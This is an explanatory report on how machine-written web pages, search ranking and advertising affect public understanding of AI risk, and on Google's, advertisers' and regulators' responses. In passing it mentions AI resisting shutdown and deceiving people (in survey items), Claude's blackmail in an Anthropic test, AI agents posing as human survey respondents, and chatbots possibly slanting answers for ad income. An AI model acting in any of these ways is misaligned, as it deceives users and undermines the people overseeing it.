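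In Mishra's data, 45% thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and regular users did no better than others. Someone who believes this has little reason to doubt what a chatbot says about an AI accident or safety test. The mistake is understandable, since many chatbots do search the web before they answer.

Bryson Gillette ran the closest thing to a test on AI risk. Fewer people knew that AI can already act to prevent its own shutdown than knew that it can deceive. The 24% of people with the highest scores were the most worried. Among them, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. So a rise in concern could mean that people are learning more.

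The test itself may partly create that link, though. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous will tend to answer that it can deceive people and resist shutdown, and will score points for both. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the survey with its own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute's involvement is a reason to want another organisation to repeat the test, but it doesn't make the answers wrong.

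### Tests over time

A few existing tests could be repeated to track public understanding over time. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, Pew Research Center gave 11,004 US adults the six questions in *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life*, which covered where people encounter AI but not its risks. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) has a more suitable test, which asks people to spot failures and risks in realistic situations. So far 960 Americans have taken it, and the results suggest that people can use AI competently while being unaware of harm in how companies develop it.

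Researchers gave people in seven countries, including the US, Germany and South Korea, a test of nine true-or-false statements about AI. About 4,300 people took it in 2023 and 4,400 others took it in 2024. The average score rose from 3.5 to 3.7 out of 6 on how AI works, and from 1.5 to 1.6 out of 3 on how reliable its output is. This is weak evidence against a sharp decline in understanding of AI risk, because the surveys were only a year apart and few of the statements relate to risk.

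The researchers also had to update one statement because AI had changed, a problem any long series will have. "AI cannot run a company" may be the right answer one year and the wrong one a few years later, so people's scores can fall even if their beliefs stay the same.

*Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, describes six rounds of surveys in the US between September 2024 and July 2025. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, the German institute behind the project, tested people's knowledge and asked them to predict their own scores. An analysis of these data could show whether knowledge changed during those ten months and whether people noticed.

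Future online surveys may be less trustworthy. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents could fill in a survey meant for people, about how they understand AI. If agents made up 5% of respondents and answered everything correctly while people averaged 50%, the measured average would be 52.5%. That 2.5-point increase could hide a real decline in people's understanding.

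### Where people learn about AI

Machine-written pages can only affect people who come across their claims. In Bryson Gillette's survey, the top sources of information on AI were social media, traditional news media and science communicators. A video or newspaper article passes on a machine-written page's claims only if whoever made it relied on that page.

Search matters more when news breaks. In March, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 28% of US adults turn first to a search engine to learn more about a breaking story and 19% turn first to social media. In 2018 these shares were 15% and 9%, and 54% went first to a preferred news organisation.

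Few US adults turn to chatbots for news. In August 2025, Pew Research Center found that 9% got news from them often or sometimes and 75% never did. Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) describes a May 2026 Gallup survey in which 7% relied on AI tools for news a great deal or a fair amount. But people also see AI-written answers when they use search engines. Pew found that 65% at least sometimes saw AI summaries in their search results in August 2025, and 45% saw them often.

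For a rough estimate, suppose everyone learns about an AI story only from the place they turn to first. Suppose also that 13.6% of the sites searchers open are mostly machine-written, which is the share He and Govindan found in Bing's results for how-to questions. Searchers' visits to such sites would then make up 3.8% of everyone's exposure to the story (0.28 × 0.136). If links on social media led to these sites just as often, the total would be 6.4%.

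Many of those sites exist to sell something else, such as plumbing. In He and Govindan's data, about 24% of machine-written sites published articles or product recommendations and visibly carried ads or affiliate links. Counting only these sites lowers the estimate to between 0.9% and 1.5%.

About 1% to 6% is therefore plausible for direct visits, but the true figure could lie outside that range. Established news sites probably rank better for AI news than for how-to questions, which would make the true figure lower. He and Govindan's system misses text from the newest models, which would make it higher. The estimate also leaves out AI summaries and machine-written articles in ordinary newspapers.

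### How exposure could change beliefs

People tend to rate a statement as more true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of earlier experiments and found an effect of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.4, the average repeated statement would be rated higher than about 66% of new ones. Most of the experiments used trivia, which people had little reason to care about.

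The first repetition of a statement increases people's belief in it the most. In *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect*, Hassan and Barber showed people statements up to 27 times and found that each further repetition added less. Two pages with the same wrong figure for METR's time horizons could therefore create much of the false belief that 20 would. Repetition also makes true statements more believable, so accurate machine-written pages could help people remember correct facts.

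Readers might protect themselves if they could recognise machine-written text, but most can't do so reliably. *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or a model had written short self-descriptions, such as dating profiles. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They wrongly took contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer.

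Practice seems to help people a great deal in recognizing machine-written text. For their 2025 paper *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked people who often use language models for writing to judge whether 300 articles were machine-written. The majority vote of five such people was wrong about only one article.

Knowing that machine-written text is common can also make people doubt accurate pages. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Altay and Gilardi tested this in 2024 with 4,976 people in the US and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made it seem less accurate, even when it was true and a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling it "false".

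Such doubt can do more harm than good when most of what people read is accurate. Suppose someone meets 100 true claims about AI risk and 5 false ones, and believes 60 of the true ones and 3 of the false. If suspicion made them believe a tenth fewer of each, they would reject 6 more true claims but, on average, less than one more false claim. Machine-written pages could have this effect even on people who have never read one, since most of the Americans Dolezal and colleagues surveyed already expected such text to bring more false information.

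### The case that the worry is exaggerated

In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. Anyone who wanted false stories could already find more than they had time to read, so more of them would change little. Most people get their news from a few familiar outlets and ignore the rest. Better-written falsehoods would also change little, because people could already write convincing ones, and attempts to persuade strangers usually have small effects.

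Studies of which websites people visit support them. In *Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites in the 2016 US Election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler tracked people's browsing and found that untrustworthy sites made up about 6% of the average American's news diet. The fifth of people with the most conservative news diets made 62% of the visits to these sites. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock did a similar study of the 2020 election and found that about 26% of Americans visited such a site, down from 44% in 2016.

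The surveys of knowledge also fit this view. People's most common errors, such as the belief that chatbots look answers up in a database, can be explained without content farms. In the test that researchers repeated, scores rose slightly as machine-written text spread.

However, the browsing studies covered political sites, which many visitors choose because they like their content. People reach content farms by searching for the answer to a question, and mostly machine-written sites were common in He and Govindan's search results. Visitors to such sites may be much more like the general public than readers of partisan fake news are, but nobody has measured this.

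AI answers also weaken the link between a page's audience and its influence. The audit of AI answer engines found that they cite little-known machine-written pages. A page with ten visitors a month could supply a sentence in a summary that thousands of people read. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote before such summaries were common, but their argument still partly applies because an engine usually draws on several sources.

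Their critique is also mainly about people believing falsehoods, and less about the range of sources narrowing or good sources becoming harder to find.

The sceptics are probably right that direct visits to bad pages can't have changed most people's view of AI. It is still unclear how much AI summaries repeat from such pages, particularly about recent events that few reliable sources have covered.

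### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Some critics worry that true but dramatic messages also leave the public worse informed, by drawing attention away from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the US and Britain read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits.

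The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not significantly less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. This direct evidence on AI risk messages counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. The experiments measured concern shortly after people read a few headlines, so they don't show whether a year of such coverage would crowd out reporting on fraud or job losses, or whether anyone learned anything.

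Campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see how the danger relates to them. Ten months later, Coxon's resignation post brought the subject of extinction to millions of people. It's too early to say whether their interest will last.

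The effect of a longer message is hard to measure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who attended a talk at Harvard about AI as an existential risk. They had chosen to come, and some may have given higher estimates of the risk afterwards because they felt that was expected of them. A change in their estimates is therefore weak evidence of how the same talk would affect the general public.

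### Other sources of confusion

Even if knowledge had fallen, machine-written pages would be only one possible cause. Fast-moving events can also leave people out of date, as the rise in METR's time horizons did early in 2026.

Experts also seem to contradict one another, partly because researchers ask them different questions. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a researcher who regretted taking part because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Grace replied that it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern.

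A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them about AI. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that their answers were very different from the headlines about doom. The two surveys may not conflict, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something happening now. But a reader who sees only the headlines will probably conclude that one survey is wrong.

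Companies add to the confusion when they simplify their own research, as Anthropic did in its thread about science fiction and blackmail. People may believe the companies less than they once did, since 74% of Americans said in a Quinnipiac poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Those who distrust the companies enough to dismiss everything they publish will miss the accurate parts.

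Political messages may be starting to matter more. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans rated AI as very or extremely risky for society. By June 2026, Pew found a seven-point gap between the parties in concern about AI. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that AI's risks were very serious. Some of the widening must come from differences between the questions. But if the gap is growing, politicians and partisan media are a more plausible explanation than content farms, which have no obvious reason to favour one party's voters.

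### How to isolate the effect of machine-written pages

A survey that linked people's knowledge to what they read would be a start. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* does something similar, matching repeated surveys of the same people with the news articles about ChatGPT they could have seen. But people who visit content farms may have known less to begin with, and a survey can only partly correct for that, so a convincing study would have to assign exposure at random.

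Researchers could recruit people by post from randomly chosen addresses and ask them to install a browser extension. Recruiting by post would also make it harder for AI agents to take part. The extension would remove ad-funded machine-written pages about AI from one group's search results, and equally high-ranking human-written pages about AI from a second group's. A third group would see the usual results. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of losing machine-written pages from the effect of having fewer pages to read. The extension could also hide AI summaries for half of each group, to find out how much of any effect reaches people through the summaries.

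After three months, everyone would take a test with answers drawn from original documents. The test should also cover how certain the original researchers were. For example, participants might have to say whether Anthropic had proved that science fiction caused the blackmail, thought it likely or ruled it out. A practical task, such as finding METR's latest figures, would show whether good sources had become easier to reach. The study team would record participants' concern separately.

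The study would need to be very large. Suppose a person who read only machine-written pages would score 20 points lower on a 100-point test, and such pages make up 5% of what people read about AI. Removing them would then raise the average score by one point. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

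A laboratory version would be much cheaper. Participants would spend ten minutes researching one question about AI risk, using search results that either included machine-written pages or replaced them with human-written ones. About 175 people in each group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Researchers could also vary accuracy and authorship independently by giving some people a human-written page with the same mistakes as a machine-written one. If both pages misled readers equally, the harm would come from the mistakes rather than from machine authorship.

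## What have platforms and advertisers tried, and did it work?

Google has changed its ranking rules many times since 2011, and advertisers have tried to stop buying space on the worst sites. These efforts and the results below concern low-quality or machine-written pages on every subject. Nobody has measured how any of these efforts affected pages about AI risk.

### From content farms to language models

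On 24 February 2011 Google announced a change to its ranking system that pushed down sites that copied others or offered readers little. According to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), the change noticeably affected 11.8% of searches, at first only in the US. A week earlier Google had released a browser extension that let people hide sites from their own results. Google did not use those choices to design the change, but it still dealt with 84% of the few dozen sites that people hid most, which is decent evidence that it pushed down sites people disliked. Google gave no figure for good sites that fell by mistake.

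The content farms of 2011 paid people to write. Google's rules treated automatically generated text as a separate violation, and in April 2022 Google's John Mueller told site owners that this included text from machine learning. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) traces how the rule changed after ChatGPT's release.

In February 2023 Google (2023) announced that it would judge a page by its quality, regardless of how it was produced. Using AI was acceptable, but using it mainly to manipulate search rankings was still spam. Google called this consistent with its earlier guidance, although Mueller had given a stricter answer ten months before. Google argued that people had once worried about mass-produced human writing too, yet nobody had proposed banning human writing. It added that automated weather forecasts and sports scores had been useful for years.

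Google also said it looks harder for signs of reliability on subjects such as health, finance and civic matters. It didn't name AI risk among these subjects, though a page about AI fraud or faked election videos might fall under one of them.

Judging pages by quality makes sense, because detecting machine-written text doesn't show whether a page is true. But the new test depends on the site owner's purpose, which Google can't observe, and nearly every owner who relies on ad income wants to rank well.

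A case from later that year shows the kind of behaviour Google had in mind. The marketer Jake Ward described copying the list of pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and using AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. Ward claimed 3.6 million visits. At the 1.5 cents per article assumed earlier, the writing would have cost $27. Causal lost more than two-thirds of its traffic between early October and mid-December, according to figures that Rijo cites. Google could evidently reduce such a site's traffic without a new rule, though in this case the articles had already drawn a very large audience.

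### The three rules of March 2024

Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) introduced three rules on 5 March 2024.

The rule on "scaled content abuse" forbids producing many pages mainly to raise search rankings, whether people, software or both produce them. Google dropped the old wording because it could no longer easily tell whether a page was purely automatic. The current version's examples include combining text from different web pages without adding value. Yu and colleagues had a model combine pages in much this way, and the results were correct more often than the originals. Google therefore has to judge for each site whether such pages add value. Rijo notes that Google has never published how many pages trigger the rule. The rule also has no clause on accuracy, so a site with a few original but false articles about AI accidents wouldn't break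 it.

"Expired domain abuse" is buying a lapsed web address and using its reputation to make worthless pages rank higher in search results. The Hairpin, a popular independent site run by women, stopped publishing in 2018 and lost its address in 2023. A Serbian DJ, Nebojsa Vujinovic, bought the address, filled the site with machine-written articles and put invented men's names on some of the original articles. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reports that Google had removed the site from its results by March 2024.

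"Site reputation abuse" is renting out part of a trusted site, for example when an educational site carries a third party's reviews of payday loans. Google began enforcing a rule against this in May 2024. In *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), published that November, Google warned site owners against moving the offending pages to another established site. It considered moving them to a new address with no reputation much less likely to be a problem, since the pages would have to rank on their own merits.

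Google now applies this third rule differently in the European Economic Area, where it may rank the rented section separately from the rest of the site but doesn't penalize it. Elsewhere, Google can still penalize the pages. Separate ranking is milder, but it stops the rented section from benefiting from the site's reputation, which is what the renter paid for.

None of these rules quite covers someone who buys a publication that is still running, as Brown Brothers Media did. The domain has not expired, and the new owner's articles are not third-party content. Google would have to show that the owner was mass-producing pages of little value, which is harder to prove than a change of ownership.

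### Did low-quality results fall by 45%?

Google changed its main ranking system when it introduced the rules. It expected this work, together with its earlier efforts, to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. On 26 April 2024 it reported a 45% reduction.

Google did not publish a definition of such content or say how common it was before the cut. A 45% cut could mean that bad results fell from 20 in every 100 to 11, or from 2 in every 100 to about 1. Google had also been working on the problem since 2022, so part of the reduction may have come before March 2024.

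The closest outside figures show the machine-written share of search results rising instead. Originality.ai, which sells an AI-text detector, tracks the top 20 Google results for 500 popular searches, such as "what are carbohydrates". It recovers the text from the Internet Archive and counts a page as machine-written if its detector scores it at least 0.5. *Amount of AI Content in Google Search Results* reports a machine-written share of 7.43% on 5 March 2024, the day of Google's announcement, 10.18% on 23 March, and 11.34% on 22 April, three days after Google finished the change.

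The company's Hindi version, *Google खोज परिणामों में AI सामग्री की मात्रा*, links the March update to a fall from 8.48% in December 2023 to 7.43%. But the fall was complete on the day the update began, so the update can't have caused it.

The rise doesn't refute Google's claim either, because not all machine-written pages are low quality. Suppose that 20 of 100 results are poor, including three machine-written ones, and four others are machine-written but good. After the change, 11 are poor, including two machine-written ones, and nine others are machine-written but good. Poor results have fallen by 45%, even though machine-written results have risen from seven to 11.

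A proper check would have people grade results for the same searches from before and after March 2024 without knowing the dates. The closest study, by Bevendorff and colleagues, covered product searches and ended in September 2023. It found that Google's updates reduced spam only temporarily. Google told Fast Company that the study looked "narrowly at product review content" and so missed the overall quality of search. That criticism is fair, though Google's own 45% figure is no easier to check.

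Penalties on particular sites are better documented. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Google Wins Small AI Battles With Updates* reports that 1.9% of about 79,000 sites examined after the March update had received a manual penalty, meaning that a Google employee had reviewed the site. These sites, about 1,500 in all, together lost around 20 million visitors a month. Three had more than a million each, but the average was 13,000, so the penalties ended some large operations and many tiny ones. If each visitor had viewed one page, at half a cent a view, the sites would together have lost $100,000 a month in advertising.

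Machine-written pages remain a minority of Google's results. Graphite found that AI had generated 12% of the articles in Google Search in May 2024. By October 2025 it put the share at 14%, according to Axios, and machine-written articles tended to rank lower. Originality.ai reports a steeper rise, to 17.31% in September 2025, but much of it came in a single month, when its figure went from 11.46% in September 2024 to 17.96% in October. That jump might reflect a change in its detector or sample.

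Both figures are far below the half of new articles that Graphite classes as machine-written. Google's efforts explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because established pages often rank well and many of them predate ChatGPT.

### The updates of 2025 and 2026

Google announces two main kinds of update. Core updates revise the ranking system in general. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* that Google completed the latest one on 24 November 2026, after 14 days. Spam updates improve the software that looks for violations. Gabe (2026) compares them in *The August 2026 Google Spam Update* to patches for spam that the main system missed.

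Google's spam updates have become much more frequent. The dates below come from the company's status page, Search Engine Journal (2026) and Schwartz's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* (2026).

| Spam update began | Days since the previous one began | Time to take full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | | 26 days 15 hours |
| 24 March 2026 | 210 | 19 hours 30 minutes |
| 24 June 2026 | 92 | 2 days 1 hour |
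| 18 August 2026 | 55 | 2 days 16 hours |
| 24 September 2026 | 37 | About two weeks expected |

The interval between Google's updates matters because a spam site earns money until Google catches it. The site that 404 Media commissioned for $365.63 would recover its cost in 37 days if it earned $10 a day from 2,000 daily views. If the owner launched it just after one update and the next update removed it, a gap of 210 days would leave a profit of about $1,730, while a gap of 37 days would leave almost nothing.

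That assumes every update catches the site. If each one catches only a quarter of such sites, the average site survives for four updates, or 148 days at the current pace, and earns about $1,480. Google doesn't publish the share it catches, so outsiders can't tell whether the faster schedule has made this business unprofitable. Google might also be updating more often only because there is more spam to remove.

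Evidence on the latest updates comes mostly from consultants who help sites recover. Gabe describes very large drops after the August update, including at a site with machine-written pages on a subject where bad advice could cause serious harm. A site that falls in ordinary results can also fall in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results, and in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. It may also disappear from ChatGPT's answers when ChatGPT relies on Google to find pages. That would make a search penalty more powerful than it was in 2011. But Gabe's clients and examples are sites that were hit, so they can't show how many spam sites escaped.

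On 15 May 2026, Google also clarified that its spam rules cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. On 1 October it added that it is "critical" for publishers to check all AI-generated text by hand, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. This is the closest Google has come to asking for accuracy, but it can't see whether publishers do the checking.

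The consultant in that headline, Lily Ray, sells advice on search. She tested 100 searches for business software. Some companies publish lists of the best products and put their own first. When Google's AI answers cited such a list, they left the company that published it out of their recommendations 83% of the time. Judging whether the lists failed would require a comparison with companies that published none, because a short answer has to omit most products anyway.

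The largest outside measurement of Google's results in 2026 came from Ahrefs, another company in the search business. Law (2026) collected a million top-ten results in June for *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content*, and about 150,000 had enough available text to test. Ahrefs' detector estimated that AI had written at least 80% of the text on 8.4% of first-place pages and 11.7% of tenth-place pages. It estimated that AI had written more than half the text on about 17% of first-place pages and 21% of tenth-place pages.

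In a second sample, Google had indexed 49% of the pages with little machine-written text and 40% of those with the most. In a third, pages with little or moderate machine-written text appeared in search results two to three times as often as pages with more. Law concludes that Google acts against bad pages, and that machine-written pages are more often bad. The figures would also fit if machine-written pages were newer and on less established sites.

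Publishers can overcome these disadvantages cheaply. To get as many pages indexed as a human-written site, a publisher has to publish about 22% more pages, which costs an extra 33 cents per hundred. A page that gets 33 views instead of 100 still earns 16.5 cents, eleven times what it cost to write.

Law saw no sudden collapse in how often Google showed the machine-written pages. However, the sample contained only pages that were still online, so it would exclude any that owners deleted after a penalty.

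### Cutting off the money

Rijo explains that the terms for AdSense, Google's ad service for small sites, ban Google's ads from any page that breaks its search spam rules. Since December 2024, Google has also rejected ads that link to sites it has manually removed from search. Under the rules as written, a site owner can lose search visitors, ad income and the ability to advertise through Google after a single finding of spam.

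AdSense was more common on the machine-written sites that He and Govindan checked than on the others, and one payee's sites had more than 290,000 posts. This doesn't prove that Google was failing to enforce its rule, because machine-written pages are allowed if they help readers, but it's hard to believe that all of those posts did.

Advertisers can also use exclusion lists, which name sites where their bidding software should never buy ads. Firms such as DoubleVerify and NewsGuard sell these lists, or ratings that serve the same purpose. In September 2023 four advertising trade bodies agreed on the signs of a made-for-advertising site: a lot of advertising for the amount of content, ads that change rapidly, many paid-for visitors, generic text and poor design. The shared definition made it easier for buyers and ad exchanges to act together.

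Among the advertisers that the ANA follows, the share of spending that went to listed sites fell from about 15% to around 1%. This is the clearest measured success in the field, at least for a small group of attentive companies. But machine-written sites kept multiplying. The agreed signs are mostly about ads and visitors, so a machine-written site with a clean layout, three ads and visitors from Google would show few of them.

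Companies that sell detection have tried to fill that gap by judging the text. But they use their own categories and don't incorporate Google's verdicts, so a site that Google has removed for spam could stay on an advertiser's approved list.

With an inclusion list, an advertiser buys space only on approved sites, so a new site earns nothing from that advertiser until it passes a check. This would discourage bulk publishing more than an exclusion list would, but it would also shut out new, honest blogs on AI safety. Lists of forbidden words carry a similar danger, because a company that keeps its ads off pages containing words such as "weapon" and "attack" withdraws money from careful reporting on AI misuse as well as from scare stories.

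### Google's conflict of interest

Google ranks pages in its search results, sells ads on many of those pages and keeps part of the money, so strict ranking can cost it ad income. When NewsGuard checked ads on 55 machine-written sites in 2023, Google had served more than nine in ten of those ads.

Google replied at the time that its advertising rules, like its search rules, concern the quality of content, not how it was made. It said it removes ads when it finds violations. It also says it accepts no payment for higher rankings and applies its spam rules to its own sites.

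Alphabet's 2024 accounts support Google to some extent. Ads on other companies' sites and apps brought in about $30 billion, most of which went to the owners of those sites and apps. Ads on Google's search pages and its other services, excluding YouTube, brought in about $198 billion. TAG's estimate of slop's share for the open web goes up to 2.4%. If that share of the $30 billion came from slop and Google kept a third, Google would earn about $240 million a year from slop. Losing 1% of the $198 billion would cost it nearly $2 billion. Google therefore has a strong reason to keep its results good enough that people don't leave.

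That reason is weaker for Google, which handles around nine in ten searches, because most dissatisfied users aren't in the habit of going elsewhere. Its conflict of interest could also lead it to spend less on finding slop than an independent search engine would, even if nobody there set out to protect slop. The slow response to Brown Brothers Media is consistent with this kind of neglect, but one case isn't enough to tell neglect from an ordinary backlog.

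The arrangement is likely to last. In September 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026) reported that Google's advertising-technology monopoly would not be broken up.

### YouTube and Wikipedia

YouTube and Wikipedia offer a useful comparison, because one pays the people who publish on it and the other carries no advertising.

In July 2025 YouTube renamed its rule against repetitious videos and described the change as a clarification. The rule now bars creators from earning ad money on "inauthentic" content, meaning mass-produced or repetitive videos. A channel that breaks it loses its ad income but can keep its videos online. This removes the advertising incentive to make more such videos without YouTube having to judge whether the existing ones are true, but creators who use a channel to sell a course still have a reason to make them.

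In August 2025 the English Wikipedia's editors made it easier to delete pages that a language model wrote and nobody checked. An administrator can now delete such a page without the usual week of discussion if it has certain signs, such as references to works that don't exist or a sentence in which the chatbot addresses its user. The editors chose signs that an honest writer would hardly ever produce, so false alarms should be rare. Anyone can avoid the rule by removing the chatbot's sentence and supplying real references, but that means doing some of the checking the editors wanted.

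Wikipedia's approach suits factual writing about AI risk fairly well. Citing a nonexistent paper is a problem no matter who does it, and a volunteer can check whether the paper exists in about a minute. But the approach depends on unpaid volunteers, and a search engine that indexes billions of pages can't copy it directly.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of text-generating AI systems to mark the output in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI to produce text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that they used AI. Articles about the dangers of AI would very probably count as such text. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

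The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start for both duties. Lawmakers later gave AI systems already on the market a few extra months to add the mark.

The duty to disclose doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Silicon Canals' policy of having a team member approve every article might satisfy that condition, however brief the review. The publishers with the worst pages are also the least likely to obey, and many are hard to identify or live outside Europe.

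A label wouldn't tell readers whether a page is accurate, which is what they most need to know. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, people trusted true headlines less when they were labelled as AI-generated. If conscientious publishers label their pages and content farms don't, readers may become suspicious of the wrong sites.

### Why enforcement is hard

The cheapest detectors fail on text from the newest models, and the better ones cost hundreds of times as much. Companies also have to balance wrongly flagging human texts against missing machine-written ones. He and Govindan cite tests of Binoculars, the free detector they used. In those tests, reducing the share of human texts wrongly flagged from 5% to 1% raised the share of machine-written texts missed from 20% to 27% in one collection and from 33% to 42% in another.

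False alarms do the most damage to people who write their own pages. Suppose Google wrongly cuts a site's visitors by 90%. To break even, an article that cost $100 must now be one that would have drawn 200,000 views without the cut, while a machine-written article need only have drawn 30, so the honest writer gives up first. Even at the 0.12% error rate that He and Govindan achieved, a detector would wrongly flag 1,200 of every million human-written sites.

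Site owners regularly complain of this kind of harm. After the June 2026 update, a commenter quoted by Search Engine Roundtable reported losing 10% to 15% of traffic despite having "no spam". Outsiders can't judge such complaints, because Google applies automatic penalties without notice. Only owners who receive a manual penalty get a written explanation and a chance to appeal. Gabe says recovery usually takes months, and a small publication may not survive that long.

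A spammer whose site is removed can start again with a new one. They lose the old site's address and its standing with Google, but they keep the prompts that generated its pages and can reuse them within hours. A spammer with many sites can treat each removal as a routine business expense.

Even with a perfect detector, Google would have to decide which machine-written pages to remove, because some are useful. One may be the only page that clearly answers a rare question about voice-cloning fraud. Removing that page would reduce public knowledge, but so would leaving up a hundred careless copies of it.

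### Revenue, rank or proof of origin

The proposed remedies affect different parts of the earlier formula for a page's profit, which depends on its views, ad revenue and cost.

| Remedy | What it changes | Where it works best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing revenue | Money per view | Sites that live on ads | Businesses selling their own services, link sellers, propagandists |
| Lowering rank | Number of views | Any site that needs search visitors | Sites that buy their visitors |
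| Proving origin | What readers and search engines can check | Pages from known organisations | False claims from a genuine source |

Removing revenue affects a limited share of machine-written sites, because only about a quarter of those in He and Govindan's data were publishers with visible ads or affiliate links. It still suits the sites discussed here, and it leaves their text available to anyone who finds it useful.

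Lowering search rankings affects a wider range of sites, because a plumber's website and a propaganda site want search visitors too. It also affects AI answers. But small reductions have little effect on pages that need only three views to pay for themselves. Removing a whole site from search results is far more effective, since the owner loses the address, the money spent setting it up and every page at once. The halt at Brown Brothers Media and the end of the revived Hairpin both involved losing access to readers from Google, although two cases can't show how many other sites carried on elsewhere.

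The usual way to prove origin is a digital signature, a code that lets software confirm who published something and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures are more practical than marking everything a model writes, because rewording can destroy a hidden mark. If METR signed its reports, a search engine could show the original above the retellings, and a reader could tell at once which page had the current figures. This would help with sources that have become hard to find, which the other two remedies address only indirectly.

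A signature wouldn't have stopped the error about Claude's blackmail, because the simplest version of that story came from Anthropic's own account on X and would have carried a valid signature.

### Does advertising in AI answers solve the problem?

AI companies have begun to put ads beside their answers. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the US in February 2026. It labeled them, kept them separate from the answers, and promised that advertisers would not influence what the chatbot writes. Google was testing search ads in AI Mode by September, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

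If people read the AI's answer and never visit the pages behind it, the ad money goes to the AI company, and a content farm that depends on ads earns nothing from those readers. If this went far enough, it would remove the motive for writing such pages, but that is still a long way off. Losing half the clicks makes little difference to the profit on a page that cost 1.5 cents to produce, but it can make a reported article unprofitable.

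The motive for publishing spam also shifts to companies that want to appear in AI answers, which don't need ad income or even human readers. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of one network that does this, explains why it is easier than traditional search spam. A search spammer usually has to run or break into websites and build links to them. Someone who targets AI answers only needs an article to be among the pages the engine retrieves, and can publish it on a platform the engine already treats as reliable.

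The most effective remedy, removing a spammer's own site from Google's search results, works less well when the spam is on a large blogging platform. Google can't sensibly remove the whole platform over a few spam accounts. The platform's owner would have to find those accounts, and may earn ad money from their pages.

Researchers can measure whether content farms still profit from AI answers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes a method of running popular searches, collecting the pages that Google's AI summaries cite, and recording which pages carry ads and whether they support the summary's claims. The same method would work for a few hundred questions about AI risk.

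Ads in answers also give AI companies a conflict of interest like Google's, because the company that chooses the sources and writes the answer now earns more when people keep asking questions. On AI risk, the company also has an interest in how its own product is described. A chatbot could help sell AI by playing down the danger, and might also do so by exaggerating AI's power. The promise to keep advertisers from influencing answers doesn't address either interest.
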